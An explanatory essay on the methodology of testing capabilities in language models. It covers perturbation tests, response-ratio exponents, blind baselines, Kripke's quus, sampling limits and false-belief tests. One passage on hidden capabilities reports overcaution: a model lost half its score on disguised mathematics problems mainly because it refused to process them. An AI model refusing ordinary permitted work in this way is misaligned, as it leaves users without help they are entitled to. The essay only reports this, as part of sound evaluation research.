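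Very specific capabilities are a problem here too. Harding's earlier criteria for representation are relative to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general account should avoid this relativity, because a state that represents something should help to explain a model's behaviour across a range of tasks. If the capability is answering one query, the tester has to look beyond it to find such a range.

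### Is the test too coarse or the task too narrow?

Harding and Sharadin present coarse-grainedness as a limitation of their test, but in some of these cases the problem comes at least as much from how the task is described. Every change to a sentence is relevant to translation only if translation must preserve everything about the sentence. The translator of a poem may need to consider whether the English has "film" or "movie", because the words differ in length and sound. Someone translating a washing-machine manual needs to preserve only the meaning, so many changes are irrelevant to that task.

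Engineers routinely take the second view. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* lists 24 relations for translation, many of which require an equivalent output when the tester removes full stops, reverses upper and lower case, or replaces a verb with a synonym. Each relation is a claim about what translation must preserve, and each has exceptions. For example, capitalising every letter removes the difference between "polish" and "Polish".

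Describing a capability more broadly changes what a test measures, and different choices of description can lead to different conclusions about the same models. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examines tests of whether a system can tell which expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he" in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". The datasets are based on competing definitions of this capability, and models rank differently on them. A tester who broadens a capability so that irrelevant changes become possible should say so, because the result will be about the broader capability.

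Exact copying shows that the description is not always at fault. Every character matters in this task, and a version in which some characters didn't matter would be a different task. Copying is also familiar and easy to test. If the tester changes the fifth character of the text, only the fifth character of the output should change, and in the same way. A machine that prints the text backwards changes a character near the end instead. The two-sided test can't distinguish this machine from one that copies correctly because the test's first condition ignores where and how the output changes, and it would be odd to blame the task for that.

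### Measuring how much the output changes

A graded measure would avoid some of these problems, because it only needs some changes to matter more than others and doesn't need any change to be completely irrelevant. Replacing "boat" with "goat" in "The boat sank" alters one letter and most of the meaning, while replacing "boat" with "ship" alters all four letters and little of the meaning. A French translation should change more for "goat" than for "ship", and may not change for "ship" at all. The output of the machine that prints the sentence backwards changes by one letter for "goat" and four for "ship". The original test treats all these responses alike, as long as the output changes.

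A tester who compares two responses in this way also doesn't have to decide how large a response must be to count. Gain and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they looked at how replacing the source and replacing the reference each changed the score of a single translation. But Harding and Sharadin use their test to decide which outputs to count and which to discard, so a graded measure would still need a cutoff, unless the tester weights the outputs differently instead of discarding any.

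Purity's results show how much the threshold can matter. With a threshold of zero, Purity reports a pair if even one Chinese character is missing. At that setting it reported 420 pairs over the two translators, and 331 of them (79%) contained real errors. With a threshold of two characters, it reported 122 pairs, and 115 (94%) contained real errors. With a threshold of five, it reported only 13 pairs, all of which contained real errors. A developer with little time may prefer a higher threshold, while someone checking medical instructions would probably want a lower one.

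The tester also has to grade the changes to the input. Golsefid increased the severity of seven kinds of change step by step and found that the point at which a model collapsed depended on the kind of change, so a single average would hide these differences. For copying, measuring only the size of a change is not enough. If the tester changes one character of the input, a perfect copier and a machine that prints the text backwards both change exactly one character of their output, and only the position of that character distinguishes them.

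## What a finite set of perturbations can establish

When a model's inputs and output are numbers, a tester can predict whether the output should change and by how much. Such predictions are a numerical kind of metamorphic relation, and *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) uses them to work out how many different changes to the inputs a tester needs to find out which inputs a model uses.

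Their example is a model that is given a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and outputs the droplet's speed. To do this properly, the model needs three numbers: the pixels the droplet moves per frame (m); the millimetres per pixel (c), which it has to work out from the ruler; and the frames per second (φ), which the prompt states. The speed is m × c × φ. A droplet that moves 20 pixels per frame, at 0.1 millimetres per pixel and 500 frames per second, is falling at 1,000 millimetres per second.

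### From responses to exponents

Khanbayov and colleagues consider models whose reported speed has the form

π = κ · m^θ₁ · c^θ₂ · φ^θ₃,

where κ is a positive constant. They call these models log-linear, because the logarithm of the output is a linear function of the logarithms of the inputs. Each exponent θ measures how strongly the output depends on one input. If it is 1, doubling the input doubles the reported speed, and if it is 0, the model ignores the input. A model that measures correctly has the exponents (1, 1, 1), and a model that always reports the same speed has (0, 0, 0).

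The tester multiplies the inputs by known factors a₁, a₂ and a₃ and divides the new output by the old one. The result is the response ratio r, and

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃.

The constant κ cancels out of the ratios, so a model whose speeds are all ten times too high gives the same ratios as an accurate one. The inaccurate model still counts as attempting the task, like the model whose sums are always one too high. The tester also doesn't need to know the droplet's true speed.

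The experiment uses three changes. The first relabels the ruler so that each mark stands for, say, twice the length, and changes nothing else in the picture. The second enlarges the whole frame, including the ruler, but keeps the ruler's labels the same. If the frame doubles in size, the droplet moves twice as many pixels and each pixel covers half as many millimetres, so the speed should stay the same. The third changes the frame rate given in the prompt. The table shows the response ratio for four log-linear models when each change is by a factor of 2.

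| What the model does | Exponents | Ruler's stated scale doubled | Whole frame doubled in size | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures correctly | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always reports the same speed | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the ruler's scale cannot distinguish the model that ignores the ruler from the one that always reports the same speed, because neither output changes. Enlarging the frame does distinguish them, but it cannot by itself distinguish the constant model from one that measures correctly. Each change used alone has the weakness of one half of the two-sided test, since doubling the ruler's scale is a relevant change and enlarging the frame is an irrelevant one. Even with both changes, the tester can't tell whether the model uses the frame rate.

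### Why three inputs need three changes

The three equations can be solved one at a time. Doubling the ruler's scale gives log r = θ₂ log 2, which determines θ₂. Doubling the frame gives log r = (θ₁ − θ₂) log 2, which determines θ₁ because θ₂ is already known. Doubling the frame rate determines θ₃.

For the general case, suppose there are n inputs and k changes. The tester writes the logarithms of the factors for each change as one row of a grid with k rows and n columns, the design matrix U. For the three changes above,

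U = log 2 × [0 1 0; 1 −1 0; 0 0 1],

with semicolons between the rows. All the results together are then log **r** = Uθ, where **r** lists the k response ratios. Two log-linear models with exponents θ and θ′ give identical results if and only if U(θ − θ′) = 0.

If U has fewer than n independent rows, some non-zero list of numbers d satisfies Ud = 0, and the tester cannot distinguish a model with exponents θ from one with exponents θ + d. When the tester only relabels the ruler, d can be (1, 0, 1), which is the difference between the model that ignores the ruler and the constant one. If U has n independent rows, there is no such d and the results determine every exponent. A tester therefore needs at least n changes for n inputs, and any n independent changes are enough.

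The paper's title slightly overstates this theorem. One change, such as relabelling the ruler, can show whether a log-linear model uses one particular input, but it can't show this for two or more inputs. This matters because a model that tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler may only need help reading the scale, whereas a constant model isn't measuring anything.

A larger change of the same kind adds no information about the exponents. If the tester multiplies the ruler's scale by 4 instead of 2, the equation becomes log r = θ₂ log 4, which is the earlier equation multiplied by two. The constant model and the model that ignores the ruler both still give a ratio of 1, whatever the factor. A larger change can still help when outputs are noisy, because its effect is easier to detect. Testing both sizes also lets the tester check whether the model is log-linear, because the ratio for a factor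 of 4 should then be the square of the ratio for a factor of 2.

The theorem covers only the inputs on the tester's list. Suppose a model ignores the droplet's position from frame to frame and instead uses the length of the blur behind it. The blur also doubles when the frame doubles in size, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the model tracks the droplet. This is the problem of unnamed rival explanations again. The tester also has to predict the right response to each change. Khanbayov and colleagues report that an earlier version of their protocol wrongly predicted that doubling the stated frame rate should halve the speed. Doubling the rate halves the time between frames, so the speed should double.

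### The best score without looking

Khanbayov and colleagues also asked the models directly how many millimetres lay between two marks on the ruler, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the stated value. Interpreting a score on such a question requires knowing what a model could score without looking at the ruler. This *blind baseline* can be calculated before running any model.

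The ruler's scale appeared equally often in its original form, halved and doubled. For an original value c, the acceptable answers run from 0.45c to 0.55c for the halved ruler, from 0.9c to 1.1c for the original and from 1.8c to 2.2c for the doubled one. These ranges don't overlap, so any particular answer is correct for at most one of the three rulers. If a model ignores the ruler, each answer it gives therefore has at most a 1/3 chance of being correct. Choosing answers at random can't raise its expected accuracy above 1/3, because that accuracy is an average of these chances. A model that always answers c achieves exactly 1/3, so the blind baseline is 1/3.

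More generally, the baseline is the share of items in the most common condition. If half of the items had the original ruler, a blind model could score 1/2 by always answering c. This assumes that the ranges of acceptable answers don't overlap. If the two scales were c and 1.15c, an answer of 1.05c would be correct for both. It also assumes that nothing else in the video or prompt reveals which ruler is present. If the doubled ruler appeared only in the darker videos, a model could beat the baseline by using the brightness instead of reading the ruler.

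A common alternative is to remove the input and run the model again, as researchers did when they hid the premises of MNLI. This measures one system's score without the input, which may be lower than the blind baseline, the highest score any system could expect without it. The baseline depends heavily on the task. If a tester draws pairs of two-digit numbers at random, the most common sum is 109, which comes from 90 of the 8,100 pairs, so a model that always answers 109 scores about 1.1%. A model given only the first number can do no better, because the second is equally likely to be any of 90 numbers. On a yes/no task where both answers are equally common, the baseline is 50%.

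### Three models and a falling droplet

The experiment's videos show tiny droplets falling 6.6 centimetres onto a water-repellent surface. Khanbayov and colleagues combined each of 27 clips with the three versions of the ruler and three wordings of the prompt, giving 243 questions per model. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a commercial model from early 2026, and two smaller models with public weights, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B.

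On the ruler question, the two Qwen models each got 0 out of 243 right, and Gemini got 1 out of the 240 answers that could be read automatically. All three scores are far below the blind baseline of 1/3, but the models could still have been ignoring the ruler, because the baseline is the score of the best blind strategy and most blind strategies do worse. Gemini answered 1 millimetre in 236 cases and Qwen3-VL in all 243, while Qwen2.5-VL answered 0.5 in 214 cases and 1 in 27. The marks were a sixteenth of an inch apart, or 1.5875 millimetres, so none of these answers was within 10% of any of the three stated values.

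The researchers had at first made the same mistake, assuming that the marks were 1 millimetre apart. They discovered the error because the speeds they calculated from the video differed by 40% on average from the speeds expected in free fall. With the correct spacing, the difference fell to 6.7%. If the marks really had been 1 millimetre apart, Gemini and Qwen3-VL would have scored about 1/3 instead of almost zero with the same answers, even though they would have been no better at reading rulers.

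Khanbayov and colleagues also told each model to ignore the video and always report a speed of 1.5 metres per second and the original ruler's true spacing. All three models did so in all 81 trials, and each scored 27/81, or 1/3. The models scored higher when told to ignore the video than when they tried to answer the question. Khanbayov and colleagues conclude that the design can't distinguish any of the models from the same model under this instruction. The scores clearly differ, but both sets of answers are largely fixed, and the test can't show whether a model gives fixed answers out of habit or on purpose.

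The reported speeds give a fuller picture, but only for Qwen2.5-VL, the one model that received all three kinds of change.

| Change | Factor | Ratio if the model measures correctly | Average ratio for Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler's stated scale | ½ | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Ruler's stated scale | 2 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Size of the whole frame | ½ | 1 | 0.91 |
| Size of the whole frame | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
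| Stated frame rate | ½ | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Stated frame rate | 2 | 2 | 4.57 |

Halving the ruler's scale gives θ₂ = log 0.79 / log 0.5, or about +0.33, but doubling it gives θ₂ = log 0.81 / log 2, or about −0.31. No single exponent fits both, so the model isn't log-linear and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Qwen2.5-VL reported 1.5 metres per second in 214 of the 243 answers, but in 24 of the 81 answers with the original ruler it reported 3.5. The average seems to have fallen because changing the ruler in either direction made the higher answer rarer. The result for the doubled frame rate is also unstable, with an average ratio of 4.57 but a median of 1.25.

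The theorem's main assumption therefore failed for the only model to which Khanbayov and colleagues could have applied it in full. They can still say the model behaves roughly like a constant one, since the speeds it gave hardly depended on the ruler or the size of the frame, but they can't derive this from the theorem. Gemini's ratios for individual clips varied too much to classify, and Qwen3-VL's were mixed.

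They also gave the models the ruler's scale as text. None of the three responded correctly to both the scale and the size of the frame, so trouble with reading the ruler can't be the whole explanation. The models may have failed to convert pixels into millimetres, or the unusual mixture of text and video may have confused them. All the clips come from a single recording session with one camera, one ruler and one kind of event, because the researchers lost the data from a second usable session. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well models measure speed in general, but the theorem and the blind baseline don't depend on them.

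### How much the family of models matters

Three changes are not enough unless we assume the model is log-linear. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptions no computer program could produce, log-linear models are the only ones for which the response ratio never depends on the starting point. For other models, a ratio measured at one starting point may not hold at another. For example, a model might measure speeds correctly up to 2 metres per second and report 2 for anything faster. Doubling the ruler's scale would then double the reported speed of a slow droplet but leave that of a fast one unchanged.

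Addition isn't log-linear either. Doubling the first number in 23 + 34 multiplies the sum by 80/57, or about 1.40, whereas doubling it in 10 + 90 multiplies the sum by only 1.10. A tester can use differences instead of ratios, and assume that the model's answer to x + y has the form ax + by + c, where a, b and c are constants. Three queries are then enough to find the constants. If the model answers 57 to 23 + 34, and 58 to both 24 + 34 and 23 + 35, then a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, and the model will add any two numbers correctly. These three answers determine infinitely many others only because the tester assumed in advance that the function had this form.

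### Kripke's quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke devised the classic example of a function of a different form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives his definition of "quus", written ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and
x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her previous answers fit quus as well as they fit addition.

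A model that computed quus would pass the two-sided test on 23 + 34, and any other test in which both numbers stay below 57, however many changes the tester made. It would answer some queries differently from a model that adds, but the tester would have difficulty finding them. Systems that agree on every input need separate treatment.

Kripke's question was about meaning. His sceptic lets us use every fact about a person's past behaviour and mind, and asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant addition. Someone testing a model has the more modest question of which function it computes, and can ask it for 68 + 57. If it answers 125, it isn't computing Kripke's function, but it may be computing one that differs from addition at 1,000 or at a million.

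The tester could in principle rule out every such function for two-digit numbers by trying all 8,100 pairs, at least for one wording and one set of background conditions. Trying every pair soon becomes impossible for larger numbers. There are 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and testing them all at a million queries per second would take about 2.6 million years.

### Replies to the sceptic

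Many philosophers have replied that what a person means depends on her dispositions, or what she would answer if asked. A person who means addition would say 125 if given the sum, even if nobody ever gives it to her. Kripke's sceptic responds that dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. The sceptic can then redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers.

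The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes an answer from Simon Blackburn, who compares the person with a glass. A glass is disposed to break if struck on a distant star, even though it would decay before it got there. A person may likewise be disposed to give the right sum for numbers she could never reach. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on the star without changing its nature, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain she could also beat the world chess champion, but this doesn't mean she has that potential now.

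Some of these questions have clearer answers for a language model. If its weights, software and settings are all fixed and the temperature is zero, its output is fixed for any input that fits in its context window, including sums that nobody has typed in. There is therefore a fact about how it would answer 68 + 57, although the tester can learn such facts only by running the model. There is no such fact for numbers too long for the model to take in. Harding and Sharadin's definition partly avoids this problem because it covers only the queries that the tester has chosen, but a conclusion about two-digit sums then does not extend to longer ones.

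Dispositions also make mistakes hard to recognise. Suppose someone who forgets to carry always answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses Jared Warren's proposal to consider only stable dispositions in normal situations, when the person is clear-headed and nothing is interfering with her thinking. Critics reply that this helps only if the description of a normal situation already assumes that she means addition.

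A second group of replies appeals to simplicity. The philosopher David Lewis argued that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quus, because quus requires doing different things in different cases. James Shaw similarly holds that we mean addition because it is the most regular continuation of what we already do. Kripke and Crispin Wright objected that people know they mean addition without comparing hypotheses about their own past behaviour. This objection has little force against a tester, who sees the model from outside and does have to compare hypotheses. Harding and Sharadin's test depends on finding the best explanation of an output, and without some preference for simpler explanations, quus would always explain the output as well as addition does.

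But the simplest rule for a person may not be the easiest one for a neural network to learn. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) connect Kripke's argument with models they trained to add. The models were nearly always right within the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, even though the same rule applies to both. Barman and colleagues tried six remedies from earlier research. Many improved accuracy on longer numbers, some by a good deal, but none removed the collapse. The models resemble quus only in that their success on one range of numbers was a poor guide to the next; they didn't answer 5 beyond the boundary. That resemblance still gives testers a practical reason to take such functions seriously.

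Kripke's own answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was to stop looking for a fact about the individual. On this view, we may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and if even her mistakes look like mistakes in adding. This is close to how people judge each other in practice, and it explains why the child who forgets to carry still counts as adding. Barman and colleagues point out that other people go on correcting a speaker, whereas a benchmark used to test a model contains only people's past judgements on a fixed set of cases. They add that agreement about the right answer doesn't show what ability produces it.

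Other philosophers reject Kripke's demand. Some hold that when someone means addition by "plus", that is a basic fact that nothing simpler can explain, a view Kripke called desperate. John McDowell argues that the puzzle rests on the false assumption that to understand a word is to interpret it. If he is right, there may be no puzzle about meaning, but the tester's problem remains because it concerns what a model will output rather than what anything means.

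Asking the model to state its rule doesn't establish which rule it follows either. Barman and colleagues suggest testing separately whether a model can write a general formula for a word problem and whether it can apply the formula to new numbers. This can show where a model goes wrong, but a model that writes "x + y" may still not follow the formula for large x. Kripke's sceptic raises the same objection to people who explain addition as counting two heaps of marbles together. By "count", they may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for small heaps.

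### Assuming more about the function

Mathematicians can sometimes exclude functions like quus by assuming that the unknown function has certain symmetries. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, begin with quus and then consider functions that turn one list into another, such as reversing a list. They assume that replacing each element with another and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function first and then replacing the elements. They assume the same of deleting every element of a certain kind.

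Under these assumptions, a single example is enough. Suppose the function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. By the first assumption, it reverses every list of two different elements. Now take the list [2, 4, 3]. Deleting the 4 leaves [2, 3], which the function must turn into [3, 2], so 3 comes before 2 in the output. Deleting the 2 shows in the same way that 3 comes before 4, and deleting the 3 shows that 4 comes before 2. The output must therefore be [3, 4, 2]. The same argument works for a list of any length, so the function can't reverse short lists and do something else to long ones.

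Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could question the symmetries too. A tester could check that a model satisfies them on short lists, but would have to assume that it also does on long ones. The result is useful where someone has built the symmetries into a system or can prove that it has them. Ordinary language models have no such guarantee, and Lewis and colleagues mention that a network trained on lists of up to 20 elements may fail at 20,000 or sooner.

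### What 300 passes can show

Random sampling requires no assumption about the form of the function. Suppose a tester draws 300 queries at random and the model passes all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 4.9% for p = 1%, and smaller for any higher p. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

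In general, n passes without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate p, because (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 when p is close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a drug trial has experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a drug never causes the effect. An upper limit of 1% may not be very reassuring for a model that is asked a million questions a day, because it could still fail on 10,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester would need about three million passes without a failure.

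Random sampling from all two-digit pairs is effective against Kripke's original function, quus. Both numbers are below 57 in only 2,209 of the 8,100 pairs, so a model that computed quus would fail on about 73% of queries. Its chance of passing ten in a row would be about two in a million. A function that goes wrong only for 99 + 99 is much harder to find, and would pass a random test of 300 queries about 96% of the time. A 95% chance of finding that error would require about 24,000 random queries, so it would be better to test all 8,100 pairs.

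The limit applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the queries. If all 300 sums used numbers below 57, the tester would get the same limit, but it would not cover 68 + 57. It also may not hold for users who ask different questions from the tester's. Suppose 5% of their sums involve longer numbers than any in the test. Even if the model fails on fewer than 1% of the other sums, its overall failure rate could be almost 6%, because it might fail on every long sum. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, describes applying the rule of three to subgroups such as age groups. A tester can do the same with types of sum. If only 30 of the 300 sums required a carry, the limit for sums with a carry would be about 10%, not 1%.

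The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester used 60 sums in five wordings each, a model that can do one version of a sum can probably do the others, so the 300 trials contain less information than they seem to. Khanbayov and colleagues had this problem with their 243 questions, which came in groups of nine for each clip. They divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 9 and ρ = 0.5, the 243 questions are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. For the 60 sums in five wordings, the same correlation would reduce 300 trials to 100 and raise the limit from 1% to 3%. If the wording made no difference (ρ = 1), there would in effect be 60 trials and the limit would be 5%. When a model passes every trial, the results don't vary, so the tester can't estimate ρ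 from them and has to take it from other data or assume the worst case, ρ = 1.

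## What a failed test shows

A run of 300 passes limits how often a model can fail under the conditions of the test. A run of failures also applies only to those conditions, but the restriction matters more for failures. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if there are *some* background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. A tester can therefore show that a model can add by finding one such set of conditions, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every set, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

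Suppose a capable model fails a test half the time because the conditions don't suit it, while an incapable model passes 1% of the time through luck or a shortcut. If a tester starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be capable or incapable, a pass should raise their confidence that it is capable to about 98%, while a failure should lower it only to 34%.

A single success or failure is weak evidence about a general capability. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) imagines Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in 1,000 throws. Mandelkern argues that if she tries and hits it, she was able to hit it on that throw, but this doesn't show that she can hit bullseyes in general. An expert's single miss shows equally little. Repeated success is stronger evidence than repeated failure. If Susie hit 95 bullseyes in 100 throws, nobody would doubt her general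 ability, but an expert throwing in the dark could miss 95 times out of 100 and still have that ability.

### How a capability stays hidden

The software around a model, called its harness, can greatly affect its test results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of programming error. At first it exploited only 5% of them. When another team gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which changing the elicitation method affected results on some tasks much more than changing the model version did.

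A model can also fail a test because the format requires something other than the capability being tested. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that the word may reach the model as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit of perception, like poor eyesight in a person who can count. A cap on answer length can cause a similar failure, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a correct calculation gets no credit.

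Refusals also hide capabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lost half its score on disguised mathematics problems, mainly because it declined to process them. Harding and Sharadin consider a filter that blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. The model and filter together can't show a user such outputs, but the model itself still has the capability to produce them.

Finally, a model may do a different task from the one the tester intended. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models still gave this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash. They may have been answering the familiar riddle instead of the one in the prompt. People make similar mistakes, such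 as answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah.

### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin's evaluation protocol is meant to stop refusals and misdirected answers from counting as failures. It has five steps.

1. The tester fixes an operationalisation of the capability and generates many queries.
2. The tester chooses several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carries out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
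3. The tester turns every query into an input, runs the model and records the output.
4. Using a test chosen in advance, such as the two-sided test, the tester decides which outputs count as attempts at the task and discards the rest.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, the tester concludes that it has the capability. If it does so under none, the tester concludes that it doesn't.

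The negative conclusion in step 5 has to be provisional, because the tester has tried only several sets of conditions.

Step 4 separates two reasons for a low score. Leaving aside accidental successes,

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain why different prompts help. Putting worked examples in a prompt makes the model more likely to attempt the intended task, while asking for intermediate steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers the chance of an attempt and doesn't change the chance that an attempt succeeds.

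Discarding outputs also leaves less evidence. Suppose a tester gives 500 sums to two models. Model A attempts 400 of them and gets 380 right, while model B attempts 20 and gets 19 right. Both succeed on 95% of their attempts, but the tester knows much less about B. One way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval, which contains every true success rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

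where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. The interval is about 92% to 97% for model A and 76% to 99% for model B. (A simpler formula, which uses p̂ instead of p under the square root, would give B an impossible upper limit of 105%.)

These intervals account only for chance variation among attempts, not for uncertainty about the discarded outputs. If all of those outputs were in fact failed attempts, model A's success rate would be 380 out of 500 (76%) and model B's 19 out of 500 (about 4%). Harding and Sharadin accept that the result is less reliable when the tester discards more outputs, and they advise caution about any model that tries on only a narrow range of queries.

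### Guesses that look like non-attempts

A more serious problem arises if the tester is more likely to discard wrong answers than right ones. A model that can do a sum will usually give the right answer however the tester words the question, but a model that can't may guess, and its guess may change with the wording. The two-sided test then classifies the guess as a non-attempt because an irrelevant change to the question altered the output, so the tester discards a real failure and the model's score rises.

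The effect can be very large. Suppose a model gives the right answer to each of 10,000 long sums with probability 30%, and each of ten wrong answers with probability 7%. Whenever a sum is reworded, the model draws again from these eleven answers with the same probabilities. Suppose also that its answers change when the sum changes, so it passes the other half of the test.

| Irrelevant changes per sum | Outputs kept | Right answers among them | Score |
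|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| One rewording | 1,390 | 900 | 65% |
| Three rewordings | about 83 | about 81 | 97% |

With one rewording, the model gives the right answer both times for 9% of the sums (0.3²) and repeats the same wrong answer for 4.9% (10 × 0.07²). In general, if p is the chance of the right answer, m the number of equally likely wrong answers and k the number of rewordings, the expected score is approximately

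p^(k+1) / [p^(k+1) + m((1 − p)/m)^(k+1)].

If the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one, this score approaches 100% as the number of rewordings, k, grows. Extra rewordings are meant to make the test stricter, but here they make a weak model look better. Consistent mistakes, such as answers that are always one too high, don't cause this problem because the tester keeps them.

Harding and Sharadin could reply that picking a number at random is not an attempt to add. That is plausible for the model told to output a random number from 50 to 60, but less plausible for a model that guesses because it can't do the sum. A student who guesses the last three answers in an arithmetic exam has failed those questions, and an examiner who removed them would be grading the student only on the questions they found easy.

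Step 4 of their protocol requires the tester to choose in advance the test for what counts as an attempt. This prevents testers from looking at the answers and discarding the unfavourable ones. But this safeguard wouldn't help in the example, where the same rule applied to every output from the start.

Reporting how many outputs the tester discarded is more useful. A reader who learns that a score of 97% rests on 83 outputs out of 10,000 will treat it with caution. The tester can also report how many discarded outputs were right. In the example, 2,919 of the 9,917 were (29%). A model that ignored the sums would get almost none right, so many of the discarded outputs were probably attempts. Reporting discards by difficulty would also help. If a model "doesn't try" mainly when a sum has many carries, inability is a better explanation than a lack of trying.

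Researchers could also look for internal states that accompany trying, which Harding and Sharadin suggest considering when a model tries on only a few queries. This criterion would still count an unstable guess if the model had been working on the sum. Testers would need evidence that the internal state marks an attempt at addition, which they couldn't get from the outputs alone.

### One verb in a false-belief test

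Failures after small changes have played a large part in debates about whether language models have theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. The usual argument, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy, rests on the premise that a model with a capability should do well on every type of task for which that capability is enough. Sceptics find such a task on which the model fails. They conclude that the capability is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes elsewhere, and that we should become less confident that the model has it.

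They accept that this argument can be sound, and that a catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a capability. But they object that the argument works only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the capability, and an isolated failure often has such an explanation.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) is a good case for examining this argument. The researchers tested 17 models with public weights on 192 versions of a false-belief test that psychologists use with children. In each story, one character, say John, puts an object somewhere, and another character moves it either while John is watching or while he is absent. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "John thinks the wine is in the..." or "John goes to get the wine from the...". The right answer is the new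 place if John saw the move and the old place if he didn't. The researchers counted the place to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer.

Across the models, "thinks" improved accuracy when the character had missed the move and reduced accuracy when the character had seen it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give detailed results for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data they could search to confirm that it didn't contain the test stories. The table shows the share of answers that named the *old* place, calculated from their accuracy figures. The results are from the end of the models' initial training, and each figure is based on 48 items.

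| Model size (parameters) | "Goes", missed the move | "Goes", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |
| Perfect answers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 7-billion model got every "goes" item right when the character had seen the move, but this doesn't show that it tracked what the character knew, because it named the new place almost every time whether or not the character had seen the move. When the character had seen the move and the sentence used "thinks", the 13-billion model got only 19% right, while the smallest model got 75%. Yet the smallest model's answers hardly depended on what the character had seen, while the 13-billion model named the old place much more often when the character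 had missed the move than when the character had seen it (54% against 10% with "goes", and 94% against 81% with "thinks"). The 13-billion model therefore showed more sign of tracking what the character knew, despite its lower score on those "thinks" items.

The verb "thinks" seems to make the larger models favour the old place, whether or not the character saw the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people use the word. Someone who says "Alex thinks the shop is open" often implies that it is closed. They also found support for this in a version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They computed the difference between its internal activations for "thinks" and "goes" sentences. Adding this difference while the model processed "goes" sentences raised its accuracy for characters who had missed the move and lowered it for those who had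 seen it.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the failures don't necessarily show an absence of genuine reasoning about beliefs. The results do show that the models, at least the larger ones, were sensitive to what the character saw and strongly biased by the verb. The results can't show that this sensitivity amounts to reasoning, because the stories follow a famous format whose usual pattern a model may have learned. Kouwenhoven and colleagues would credit a model with theory of mind only if it did equally well whether or not the character had seen the move.

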